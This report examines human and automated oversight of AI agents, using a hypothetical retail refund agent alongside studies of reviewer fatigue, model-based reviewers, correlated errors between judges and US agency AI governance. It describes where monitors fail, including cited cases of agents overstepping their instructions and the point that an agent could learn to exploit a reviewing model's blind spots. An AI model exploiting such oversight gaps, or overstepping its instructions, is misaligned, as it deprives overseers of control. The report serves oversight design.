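Having reviewers decide a case before they see the agent's answer reduces over-reliance on AI, according to research cited in *Trusting the Tool*. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in a tissue sample and then saw an AI system's estimate. In 67 of 560 assessments, they switched to the AI's side of a 25% threshold. These switches corrected 29 mistakes and introduced 38, so wrong advice overturned a right answer in about 7% of assessments. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. Wrong advice had a much smaller effect than in the mammogram study, but the tasks differed too much to attribute this to the order of judgement alone.

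Deciding first takes longer, and Mitchell and colleagues note that people may dislike systems that make them think. It also doesn't suit an agent that has worked for six hours, because the reviewer would have to redo the whole job. In that case the reviewer could write down beforehand what would make the result wrong and how to test for it. The programmers who found the missing refunds in the billing task needed that kind of test because rerunning the agent's own example was not enough.

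Planted errors can measure a reviewer's attention and may help to maintain it. Mitchell and colleagues suggest inserting known mistakes into an agent's output and arranging a break, a change of task or retraining for reviewers who miss them. They don't report testing whether this improves detection, but Anthropic's experiment shows that the method can reveal how much people miss. The retailer might plant five wrong requests among the 700 its supervisors review each week and set the payment system to block any they approve. One week's five errors would be too few to estimate the catch rate, but if supervisors caught 60 of the 100 errors planted over 20 weeks, that would put the true rate between about 50% and 70%. The planted errors need to resemble the agent's real ones, or supervisors will learn to recognise them. Supervisors also need to know how the retailer will use the results, since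 Mitchell and colleagues warn that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance.

Feedback may also help. Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of hidden defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks tested something relevant, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain part of the gain, and one participant admitted suspecting a trap. Participants' confidence hardly changed, so the retailer shouldn't ask supervisors to decide which cases need a second look.

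Better displays have had mixed results. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three ways of summarising a browsing agent's work. When the agent's answer was wrong, participants caught the error 39% of the time with a flowchart of its steps, 52% with a text that cited its sources, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each display was used for different tasks, so task difficulty may explain some of the gap. The researchers then improved the list and compared it with the standard log, using 12 new participants. With the list, participants took an average of 230 seconds to correctly spot an error, rather than 271, but overall accuracy rose only from 73% to 77%. Participants who wrongly accepted an answer were also more confident in it with the list than with the log (4.8 on a seven-point scale, up from 3.6). The green ticks beside each requirement may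 have reassured them, even where the agent had ticked a requirement it had not met.

The retailer could keep the useful part of that design without the ticks. Its review screen might show "The agent assumed that the customer returned all three items" next to the warehouse record. *Trusting the Tool* cites evidence that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking them is much easier than solving the problem alone, and increase it in other cases. A reviewer can easily compare an assumption with one record, but reading a page of the agent's reasoning may take longer than deciding the refund.

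Reviewers also need to practise the work itself. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular exercises without AI, though they offer no trial of these either. Each supervisor could decide ten refunds a week with the agent switched off. A specialist could then mark those decisions to check whether the supervisors' judgement was getting worse and give the council a current human error rate to compare with the agent's.

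## What happens when agents produce more than people can review?

At three minutes a check, reviewing all 2,000 of the refund agent's daily decisions would take 100 hours a day. The agent works every day, so the checks would take 36,500 hours a year. If a full-time employee works about 1,700 hours a year, the retailer would need 21 or 22 reviewers. The agent would then save little, since an employee might decide a simple refund in about three minutes anyway.

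Reviewing the 100 large refunds takes five hours a day, the random sample of 50 smaller decisions takes two and a half, and the 20 suspicious cases take one. The total of eight and a half hours is slightly more than one person's shift, and a second agent with the same workload would double it. The retailer can copy an agent in minutes but needs months to hire and train a supervisor.

Reviewers can therefore check only some cases, and the council has to decide which. If a supervisor costs $30 an hour and a check takes three minutes, each check costs $1.50. Suppose 1% of refunds are wrong and supervisors catch 60% of the wrong ones. Checking a $20 refund then saves 12 cents on average. Checking a $100 refund pays for itself only if at least 2.5% of such refunds are wrong. This calculation leaves out the harm to customers whose valid claims the agent refuses. The result also depends on supervisors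 staying equally careful however many cases arrive, which is unlikely.

### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's attention after many approval requests, most of them harmless. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, people refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more requests. The automated check did equally well throughout the session. A refund supervisor reaches the fiftieth request halfway through an ordinary day. Fatigue may not explain the whole drop in the experiment, because testers who reached their fiftieth request may have been quicker and less careful from the start.

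Reviewers may also relax over months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code from AI agents in public software projects, covering 11,429 reviews over seven months. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines of code fell by 22% between the first tenth of people's reviews and the last tenth. The typical time from code submission to review also rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5 hours, which suggests a growing backlog.

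Better code could explain much of this. Suppliers updated their agents during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of the code's quality. They point out that approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the same months, so reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. But that pattern would also appear if the agents were improving. The decline in comments is slight evidence of habituation, though good code also needs fewer comments. The retailer could distinguish the two explanations by planting errors and comparing how many each supervisor catches in the first month and the sixth.

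### Why escalating more can catch less

A council that worries about missed errors may want to send more cases to people. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) simulated the effect of doing this when the reviewer gets tired. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might take, most of them hard to judge. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as too dangerous to allow. Software gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100, using fixed rules for clear cases and a language model for the others. Actions that scored at or above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer and the rest ran without review, so lowering the threshold sent more actions to the reviewer.

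The reviewer's reliability followed this formula:

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here ℓ is the number of reviews so far, and C is how many the reviewer can do before tiring. The reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first C reviews. Each review after that lowers the chance of catching one by two percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 would have a 60% chance of catching a dangerous action at the 45th review and a 20% chance from the 65th onwards.

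Turan then tried different thresholds and counted the dangerous actions that got through, either because the software didn't escalate them or because the reviewer missed them. (Here "dangerous" includes the actions that needed approval.)

| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Dangerous actions let through if the software escalates everything |
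|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

When a reviewer can tire, each harmless case the software escalates makes them less likely to catch a dangerous one later in the queue. Beyond a certain point, escalating more actions sends the reviewer a few more dangerous ones but leads them to catch fewer overall. A reviewer who never tired would catch every dangerous action if the software escalated everything.

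The result depends on an assumed fatigue curve, which Turan says nobody has fitted to real reviewers. The simulation also has no rest breaks, and two-thirds of its actions are dangerous, far more than in ordinary work. The labels are debatable too. When a language model played three reviewers with different attitudes to risk, one called 87 of the actions safe and another only 45. The simulation shows how more escalation could do harm, but it doesn't justify a council adopting the 64% figure.

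Whether escalating more of the refund agent's decisions catches more errors depends on how well software can pick out suspicious cases. Suppose 20 of the day's 2,000 decisions are wrong, and the 100 most suspicious include ten of them. A supervisor who catches 60% of those ten stops six. If the software escalates 400 cases instead, they might include 14 of the errors, but the supervisor has 20 hours of work in one shift. If the rush cuts the catch rate to 30%, the supervisor stops only about four. If the software chose cases at random, however, 100 would contain one error on average and 400 would contain four, so the supervisor would stop more errors by reviewing 400, even at the lower catch rate.

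In Turan's model, the reviewer is most reliable at the start, so the riskiest cases should come first in the queue. Refunds above $100 can wait a few hours, which gives the retailer time to sort them by amount and by how suspicious they look. A programmer can't sort commands this way when the agent stops and waits for approval of each one.

Yan's experiment suggests that a shorter queue won't improve a reviewer's judgement by itself. For one group, a model approved eight of the assistant's 18 actions and referred the other ten to the participants, including all seven that went beyond the task. These 44 people blocked 54% of the unnecessary actions, compared with 60% for the people who had to decide on all 18. The session took about 11 minutes, which may be too short to tire anyone, so the experiment is weak evidence about fatigue.

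### What organisations do when they fall behind

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, which the Gradient Institute prepared for the Australian government, calls this problem oversight saturation. Agents act faster than their overseers can follow, and adding agents creates more activity to follow. Automation bias, fatigue and loss of skill can then weaken human review long before a failure reveals the decline.

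At one software company, code submissions grew faster than the number of reviewers after the chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests, which are proposed changes to its code. By April 2026, the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 early in 2025. More people were also contributing, so the company's total rose to 3.1 times its earlier level. The number of reviewers rose only by half, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled.

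| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by an AI system | about 19% | about 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | about 39% | about 21% |

People didn't review less in total. The typical reviewer still wrote comments on about three pull requests a month, but approved about twice as many without comment. As the total number of pull requests tripled, the number that nobody reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Reviews with comments also became slower. The slowest tenth of pull requests with these reviews took at least 63 hours to complete before the surge, 114 at the peak and about 73 in 2026. Overall waiting times fell mainly because more of the work bypassed these reviews.

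He and colleagues found no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to submit a bug fix than a new feature soon after an AI-written change. Perhaps many of the lost reviews had caught few problems. But these measures miss defects that nobody has noticed, failures in live systems and code that will be hard to maintain. The company had also set its target in completed pull requests, which reflected the extra output but not the reduction in review.

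Public agencies face the same problem with fewer staff. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Agriculture Department, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted agents to do the work and then report back. He would let them run without a person only if the agency had a very good risk management framework, had analysed its networks and had a well-built buffer zone between its internal systems and the outside world. He also wanted continuous monitoring, and agents with "minimal privileges, minimal role".

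Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, disagreed at the same event. Phogat supports keeping humans in the loop and compared deploying AI to giving a child a gun, because whoever hands it over is still responsible for the consequences.

Phogat is right that a staff shortage doesn't move responsibility to the software, but Will's account gives no indication of where the reviewers would come from. Rojas's conditions would limit the systems an agent could reach and help staff notice an intrusion, but they would do much less about an agent that wrongly refuses a farmer's application using only the data and tools it is authorized to use. Rojas was also giving one official's view, which can't override OMB's requirement of suitable human oversight for high-impact uses.

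### Five ways to stay within the budget

An organisation that can't review everything has several options besides hiring more people:

| Option | Reviewers' work at the retailer | What the retailer gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Escalate fewer cases | Five hours a day for refunds above $100 | The chance to stop errors in the other 1,900 decisions |
| Sample finished work | Two and a half hours a day for 50 cases | Prevention; most individual errors remain undiscovered |
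| Have a model review first | Depends on how many cases the model flags | A human check on whatever the model passes |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | Less review, but staff handle the excluded cases themselves | Some of the work the agent could have done |
| Cap the agent's volume | No more than the reviewers can do | Speed, and some of the savings |

The usual advice is to escalate fewer cases. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Microsoft told US officials that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Microsoft sells software that works this way, but the budget arithmetic supports the idea. Like other escalation rules, it misses low-impact cases in which the agent is confident but wrong.

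Narrowing the agent's permissions can prevent errors that reviewers would find hard to catch. If the agent can't refund discounted bundles, nobody has to check whether it calculated those refunds correctly. The retailer could also have the agent hold each payment for a day, so that staff can cancel a batch if they find a fault. Customers would wait longer, but staff who checked a sample the next morning could prevent some losses instead of only discovering them.

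A cap on volume is the only option in the table that guarantees reviewers won't get more work than they can do. If a person has to check everything, the cap limits the agent to 8% of its current decisions, because one supervisor can make only 160 checks in eight hours. A cap that applies only to escalated cases reduces the agent's output much less. When 160 requests are waiting, the agent could stop accepting claims above $100 and tell customers that a person will reply the next day.

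*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting such limits for each reviewer, risk tier and period. The organisation would track how long cases have been waiting, the time spent on each case and the share of planted errors that reviewers catch. If the load became too great, it would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. The retailer should decide on this before January, when false claims peak. If large requests tripled to 300 a day, they would take 15 hours to review, and a manager would be tempted to tell supervisors to hurry.

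*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes governing the rate at which agents escalate requests to people. If an agent escalated too many, its scope would be narrowed or a second approver would be required. Narrowing the scope makes sense, because a sudden rise in escalations may mean that the agent is handling work it wasn't designed for. Requiring a second approver could add to the overload, since 300 requests would take 30 hours of review instead of 15. The paper also proposes recording the name of the person who gives each approval, but acknowledges that this can't control how carefully that person thinks.

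### What a sample can prove

Sampling saves reviewers time because the number of checks needed hardly depends on how much the agent produces. Suppose a reviewer checks 300 randomly chosen decisions and finds no errors. If the true error rate were 1%, the chance of this would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. The retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, whether the agent made 20,000 decisions in the period or two million. The checks take 15 hours in total, spread over six days at 50 checks a day.

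As a rule of thumb, the upper limit after a sample with no errors is three divided by the number of checks:

| Checks without an error | Error rate is probably below | Reviewers' time |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 15 hours |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 150 hours |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,500 hours |

A single error among the 300 would raise the limit to about 1.6%. The limit also assumes that the reviewer recognises every error. At the 60% catch rate in the earlier example, 300 checks that find no errors provide only as much evidence as 180 checks by a reviewer who misses none, and the limit rises to about 1.7%. A specialist should therefore check the sample, with more time per case than supervisors get for the daily queue. If the supplier changes the model on the fourth day, the six days of checks cover two agents, so the count has to start again.

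Even a sample with no errors is weak evidence about rare disasters. If the agent sent a customer's records to a stranger once in 10,000 decisions, a sample of 300 would have only about a 3% chance of catching one. To have a 95% chance, the retailer would need to check about 30,000 decisions, and by then several customers' records could have gone to strangers.

An error rate also counts every mistake equally. Twenty wrong refunds of $20 each cost the retailer $400 and make up 1% of a day's decisions, while a leak of the whole customer database would count as one error and barely change the rate. The retailer can use sampling to manage frequent, modest errors, but for rare, severe ones it needs limits that make the action impossible, such as blocking the agent from sending records outside the company.

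### When another model reviews first

A model can read all 2,000 decisions without tiring and pass only the doubtful ones to a person. Anthropic describes such a system in its coding tool. Harmless actions such as reading files run immediately, and a model checks riskier ones in two stages. A fast filter flags anything that might be dangerous, and a slower check then reviews only those actions. The model doesn't see the agent's explanations, so they can't sway it toward approval. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the tool prompts the user.

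In Anthropic's test on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents, the full system blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, though with so few cases the true rate could be about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a piece of work as permission to overwrite the work's history. Anthropic says the system does not replace careful human review where the stakes are high.

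If a model performed equally well on refunds, it would flag about 17 of the day's 20 wrong decisions and eight of the 1,980 correct ones. Supervisors could check those 25 cases in an hour and a quarter. If they caught 60% of the errors they saw, they would stop ten. Checking all 2,000 decisions at the same catch rate would stop 12 but take 100 hours. Supervisors might catch a larger share of the errors in the flagged cases, because two-thirds of those cases would be wrong and they would have less reason to relax.

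This estimate assumes that the reviewing model makes different mistakes from the agent, but often the two will make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. In one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third expected by chance. Models from the same company had more errors in common, but so did accurate models from different companies. In the same study, a model grading others overrated those less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that it would have given too.

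Adding more reviewing models helps less than their number suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, prompted five models in two different ways each, which gave them ten judges. Each judge chose the better of two responses, and the researchers measured how closely the judges' errors were correlated. They converted the result into an equivalent number of independent judges:

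effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With a correlation of 0.21, ten judges are equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. Three leading models from different companies were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. By the formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

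Using different kinds of models can help. When Hossain and colleagues added five weaker models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8. However, a majority vote of all 11 was slightly less accurate on that test than a vote of the three leading models from different companies. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with a separate class of AI judge and found that the two tended to be wrong on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other brought little benefit. The models may have learned similar habits in training or read instructions too literally, but the data could not establish the cause.

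The refund agent's trouble with discounted bundles shows how this could happen. The agent reads the returns policy, finds an item's full price and proposes to refund that amount. A reviewing model with the same policy and price list may well make the same calculation and approve the payment. It would then miss nearly every bundle error, even if it caught 83% of errors overall. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* adds that if developers train an agent to satisfy a reviewing model, the agent may learn to exploit that model's blind spots.

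The retailer can find such gaps only by having people check some of the decisions that the model passed. The daily sample of 50 should include some of these decisions, and a specialist should decide each case without seeing the model's result. Once the specialist recognises a pattern, a fixed rule may work better than another model. For bundles, the policy engine could compare each proposed refund with the amount the customer paid, which would catch the error every time without using any of the supervisors' five hours.

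## How have such councils worked in practice?

US federal agencies offer the most detailed public record of AI governance councils. They must publish inventories of their AI uses, and they had until 3 April 2026 to add safeguards to the riskiest ones. Many of these systems are not agents, but the boards that oversee them have much the same job as the retailer's council. They have to know which systems are running and stop any that don't meet the requirements.

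### The rules for high-impact AI

OMB set out the rules in M-25-21, the memorandum that also requires the boards. OMB lists 15 kinds of use that it presumes to be high-impact, meaning that the AI's output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect rights or safety. They include medical diagnosis, identifying criminal suspects and detecting fraud against government services. Agencies must apply seven minimum practices to each high-impact use:

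- test the system before use and plan how to reduce its risks
- complete an impact assessment, with an independent reviewer's comments and the signature of the official who accepts the risk
- monitor the system for harm and for changes in performance
- train the people who operate it
- provide suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate
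- let users and the public comment, where appropriate

An agency that can't inspect a supplier's model may test it with queries, or send the supplier test data and get the results back. If the supplier runs the test, the agency has to trust the results even though the supplier wants to keep the contract.

If a high-impact system still lacked one of these practices at the deadline, the agency had five options:

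| Option | Condition | Effect on the safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the missing practice | The agency documents it | All seven apply |
| Stop using the system | The agency does so safely | None needed |
| Run it as a pilot | Limited scale and duration; the Chief AI Officer certifies it; people can opt out when possible | They apply only where practicable |
| Waive the practice | The Chief AI Officer justifies the waiver in writing | The rest still apply |
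| Decide that the use is not high-impact | For a use on the presumed list, an official notifies the Chief AI Officer in writing | None required |

Agencies can use pilots, waivers and reclassification to keep a system running without meeting every requirement. Each has a legitimate purpose. A small pilot, for instance, can produce the evidence needed for an impact assessment. But members of the public can't use OMB's memorandum to force an agency to test a system, because OMB states that the memorandum creates no rights for them. That leaves enforcement to OMB, the agencies' own officials and auditors.

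### What agencies reported at the deadline

By April 2026, federal agencies had reported 3,611 AI uses, of which 445 (12%) were high-impact, according to Felt and Pan's *Governance of AI* (2026). After the deadline passed, a reporter asked 28 agencies what they had done. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* gives the results, which varied widely:

| Agency | Position after the deadline |
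|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Filled in all nine compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses; retired four others or moved them back to development |
| Labor | Listed one high-impact use; said it had paused or ended any use that fell short |
| State | Retired one high-impact use; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
| NASA | Listed one high-impact use, for which nobody had completed the independent review |
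| Energy | Moved its two deployed high-impact uses out of the category |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | Moved a records system out of the category; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some practices |
| Transportation, Commerce, Health and Human Services, Justice, Homeland Security | Published no update |

Veterans Affairs had the most work to do because its 90 high-impact uses made up about a fifth of the government's total. These uses include systems that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast exams. NASA told a reporter that its system had the proper guardrails, although its own inventory showed the review as incomplete.

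Agencies have hardly used waivers. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* (2025) covers 20 compliance plans from the previous autumn. All but three described a process for granting waivers, and no agency said it had granted one. After the deadline, FedScoop found one in use at the Department of Energy, for a tool that searches documents at Los Alamos National Laboratory. The department had waived the independent review, but it had also classed the tool as not high-impact, so the tool didn't need a waiver. Paperwork may explain why waivers are rare, since each one must be renewed every year and a decision that a system isn't high-impact does not need renewal.

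A detailed process did not guarantee a public update either. The Transportation Department's 2025 plan described a committee that reviews safety, rights and security, and a mandatory system for tracking high-impact uses, waivers and plans to reduce risk. The department was still one of the five without an update the following April.

Homeland Security published its updated AI inventory in July. Two government shutdowns had disrupted its work, though agencies had known of similar requirements since March 2024. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the Transportation Security Administration moved a screening tool into the high-impact category and described its safeguards, but called an appeal process not applicable. Customs and Border Protection moved a mobile identity system for travellers out of the category without giving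 a reason, and deleted its earlier entries on the system's safeguards. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) relabelled a licence-plate reader a "pilot", although the department said the tool had been operational since September 2025. ICE also deleted the tool's safeguard entries, all of which had read "in progress".

### Leaving the high-impact category

Reclassifying a system removes more safeguards than a typical waiver, so an agency should have a good reason for doing it. The Department of Energy may have had one. Its two reclassified uses were Microsoft's Copilot office assistant and Copilot Studio, a platform for building agents, both at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. An assistant that drafts emails is rarely the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights. Copilot Studio is a harder case because staff could use it to build one agent that books meetings and another that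 screens job applicants, and no single label for the platform would be accurate for both.

OPM, the federal personnel agency, based its hiring advice on the words "principal basis", even though hiring is on OMB's presumed list. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), OPM reasoned that if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and then adopts the AI's work, that review justifies the decision. OPM's chief information officer said some agencies had been "overly cautious". Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a tool can have a large effect on an outcome without making the decision.

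OPM's test is reasonable if officials review the data independently. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the manager has two days to choose whom to interview. At ten minutes each, the applications would take 67 hours to read. The manager will probably rely on the AI's ranking and read only the top 20. The AI would then have rejected the other 380, which would make this use high-impact under OPM's test. But the agency might never notice, because once it has decided that a use isn't high-impact, it no longer has to monitor the system for harm.

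Agencies can misuse the pilot exemption in a similar way. A licence-plate reader that has been in use for months may still be limited in scale, but an agency that calls it a pilot should be able to say when the pilot ends. The retailer's council could protect itself by requiring a written reason for every move to a lower tier, keeping the old entries, and having someone from outside the business unit check a sample of the moves.

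### Missing systems and boards that don't meet

A board can't check how an AI system is classified if nobody reports the system to it. The Small Business Administration (SBA), which guarantees loans to small companies, published its first AI inventory in March 2026, two months late, and listed no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general found that the agency had not convened its AI governance board, more than a year after OMB's deadline. The inspector general also objected to a pilot that the inventory left out. According to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026), the SBA had signed a $300,000 contract with the software company Palantir for a project to detect fraud in pandemic loans. SBA managers said the use was not high-impact, though the model might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and OMB's list of uses presumed to be high-impact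 does include fraud detection. The SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations.

In April, SBA officials had told GAO, Congress's auditor, that an "AI governance council" and a data governance board were taking part in pilot projects, according to FedScoop's *SBA behind the eightball on AI use case reporting, GAO finds*. If that council is the board the inspector general found inactive, the agency had named it and given it a role before it ever met.

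The FBI's review board, by contrast, is busy. The bureau's Chief AI Officer says every use goes through the board, which handles testing, and some go "back to the drawing board". By August 2026 the FBI had 139 approved uses, compared with 50 in the inventory it published in January, according to FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026). The bureau says the additional approvals will appear in the next annual inventory. In January, however, the FBI had not completed any of the required practices for its nine deployed high-impact uses, and its parent agency, the Justice Department, still had no updated inventory in August. The public record therefore doesn't show whether the board tests these systems thoroughly.

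Inventories can omit a lot even when an agency maintains them. The IRS, the US tax agency, had 126 active AI uses in June 2025. GAO's *IRS Actions Needed to Address Skills Gaps, Information Quality, and Strategic Management* (2026) reports that 65 of them were either too sensitive to publish or research projects exempt from publication. Even the full internal list left out AI tools used in criminal investigations, and more than a quarter of its entries lacked information on expected benefits, according to GAO findings reported by ExecutiveGov, a news site for federal managers. The IRS also had no central process for managing its AI investments.

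Agencies have been slow to correct such problems. In December 2023 GAO made 35 recommendations to 19 agencies on meeting federal AI requirements. By July 2025 three agencies had carried out four of them, according to GAO's *Federal Efforts Guided by Requirements and Advisory Groups* (2025). The report also identifies 94 AI requirements that apply to or affect the whole government, so some agencies may be struggling with the volume of rules. Nextgov's *Agencies are missing a step to share information on better AI acquisition* (2026) reports GAO's finding that the agencies it examined didn't regularly collect or share lessons from buying AI.

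### Completed forms and actual harm

All of this evidence concerns whether agencies followed the rules, and an agency can follow them without reducing harm. When Veterans Affairs fills in a field on monitoring, that shows only that it has described some monitoring. Checking whether patients are safer would require evidence such as how many tumours doctors missed before and after the safeguards were in place. An agency can also describe an appeal process that few people know about, or human oversight that it can't staff. The Agriculture Department official quoted by Will described this lack of people to keep a human in the loop.

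Systems that agencies have withdrawn are better evidence, because a retired system can do no further harm. ICE retired two high-impact systems, a tool that screened job applicants' CVs and the "Hurricane Score", which it had used since 2019 to rate, from one to five, how likely noncitizens were to abscond while their cases were pending. Homeland Security did not answer the reporter's questions, so it is unclear whether ICE retired them because of the safeguard rules, poor results or something else. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the score hadn't helped ICE as intended. But retiring a useful system can hurt people. The Coast Guard retired a tool for spotting people in distress in the water, and the inventory doesn't show whether its replacement, if there is one, works as well.

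Even so, the paperwork has some value. ICE and Customs and Border Protection deleted safeguard entries, which outsiders could see only because both agencies had published earlier versions. The inventory also showed, a year late, that ICE had been using an AI translation tool in immigration interviews since June 2025.

### Caseloads and refusals at Microsoft

Microsoft publishes more about its caseload than most of the federal boards do. Its staff must submit a project for a "Sensitive Uses" review if foreseeable use or misuse could seriously affect someone's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) reports more than 1,900 submissions since 2019, over 450 of them in the year to June 2026. More than 30% of that year's submissions concerned agents or similar systems.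 In the same year, the company handled nearly 2,500 other reviews of generative AI products and features.

Microsoft's Responsible AI Council, led by the company's president and its chief technology officer, holds quarterly oversight meetings. It could not also hear 450 cases, or nearly two every working day, so a specialist office runs the reviews. For ordinary generative AI products, employees answer a short set of factual questions, and software uses the answers to select the requirements. This saves the specialists time, but a wrong answer can lead to the wrong requirements, just as a wrong label can in a federal inventory. Microsoft says it has added quality checks on the results.

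A count of submissions can't show how often reviewers refused a project or made a team change it. Microsoft has claimed that it declined to build and deploy certain AI applications, according to Biometric Update's *Microsoft outlines approach to regulating risks of its biometric tech*, which suggests that reviewers' objections can stop a project. An outsider would learn more from a yearly count of approvals, approvals with conditions, withdrawals and refusals, even without project names. Withdrawals matter because a team that expects a refusal may give up before the decision, so refusals alone could understate the reviewers' influence.

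### What two hospital pilots can show

Hospitals can measure outcomes more directly, because they already record diagnoses and lengths of stay. Joseph (2025), in *Enabling Responsible, Secure and Sustainable Healthcare AI*, recommends that hospitals combine a steering committee with monitoring, training and security, and describes two pilots. One system predicted how long patients would stay, using 3,184 hospital stays in four units. In the units that acted on its predictions, the average stay for patients with complicated discharges fell by 5% to 10% compared with the period before the pilot. The other system checked 1,126 chest scans alongside radiologists. Detection of small nodules that needed follow-up rose by 8 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 14), and reporting took no longer.

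Joseph credits governance and the other measures with greater acceptance and impact. The pilots can't support that conclusion because neither had a comparison group using the same software without the governance. A good nodule detector might have found just as many nodules without a committee. A council should still ask for the kind of evidence the pilots collected. Both measured a result that matters to patients, and the radiology pilot also checked whether the software slowed down reports.

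### How AI laboratories oversee their own decisions

The companies that build the most advanced models have published safety frameworks, which are policies for identifying and controlling catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve of these documents against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. On governance alone, the median was 20% and the highest score was Anthropic's 49%. A company that matched the best commitment in any of the frameworks on each governance criterion would have scored 75% for governance.

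| Governance element | Highest score | Results across the twelve companies |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure for deciding whether to develop or release a model | 75% (six companies) | Ten scored 50% or more |
| Committee of managers responsible for risk | 90% (G42) | The median was 0% |
| People who can challenge management's decisions | 50% (OpenAI, G42, NVIDIA) | Seven scored 10% or less |
| Internal audit | 50% (Microsoft) | Seven scored 0% |
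| External audit | 90% (G42) | Anthropic scored 75%, for reviews limited to procedure |
| Oversight by a board-level risk committee | 90% (OpenAI, Naver) | Nine scored 10% or less |

Most of the companies had written down how they would decide whether to release a model, but far fewer had committed to letting anyone independent check it. An audit limited to procedure, like Anthropic's, can show that the right people signed the right reports, but not that the model was safe enough to release.

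Under OpenAI's framework, the Safety Advisory Group reviews evidence and recommends what to do, but the company's leaders may decide without it. The group scored 90% as an advisory committee even though it has no veto. The safety committee of OpenAI's board of directors can review the leaders' decisions, and the board can reverse them, which gives it a veto.

The scores measure what companies promised in writing. A company might have a strong audit team that its framework never mentions, or might ignore a procedure that earned it 75%. The criteria are modeled on earlier work by Siméon Campos, who co-wrote the paper, and another assessor might weight them differently. The frameworks concern catastrophic risks from a company's models, so a low score is weak evidence of how well the company governs its own office agents.

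Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and reasons, outsiders can't easily tell whether a company has learned something or lowered its standards. Customs and Border Protection caused the same problem when it deleted its safeguard entries. The law may discourage clearer promises, because California can fine a large developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, and "we may consider pausing" is much harder to break than "we will pause".

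### Delay, and the argument that councils save time

Businesses and agencies often complain that governance slows them down, and some of the federal evidence supports them. In the 2025 compliance plans, the Transportation Department named its security and compliance processes among the things that "create friction". The Energy Department complained that staff couldn't use the latest AI tools because the services were waiting for a government-wide security authorisation. But agencies more often blamed poor data, old IT systems and a shortage of skilled staff, and a faster governance board would not fix those problems.

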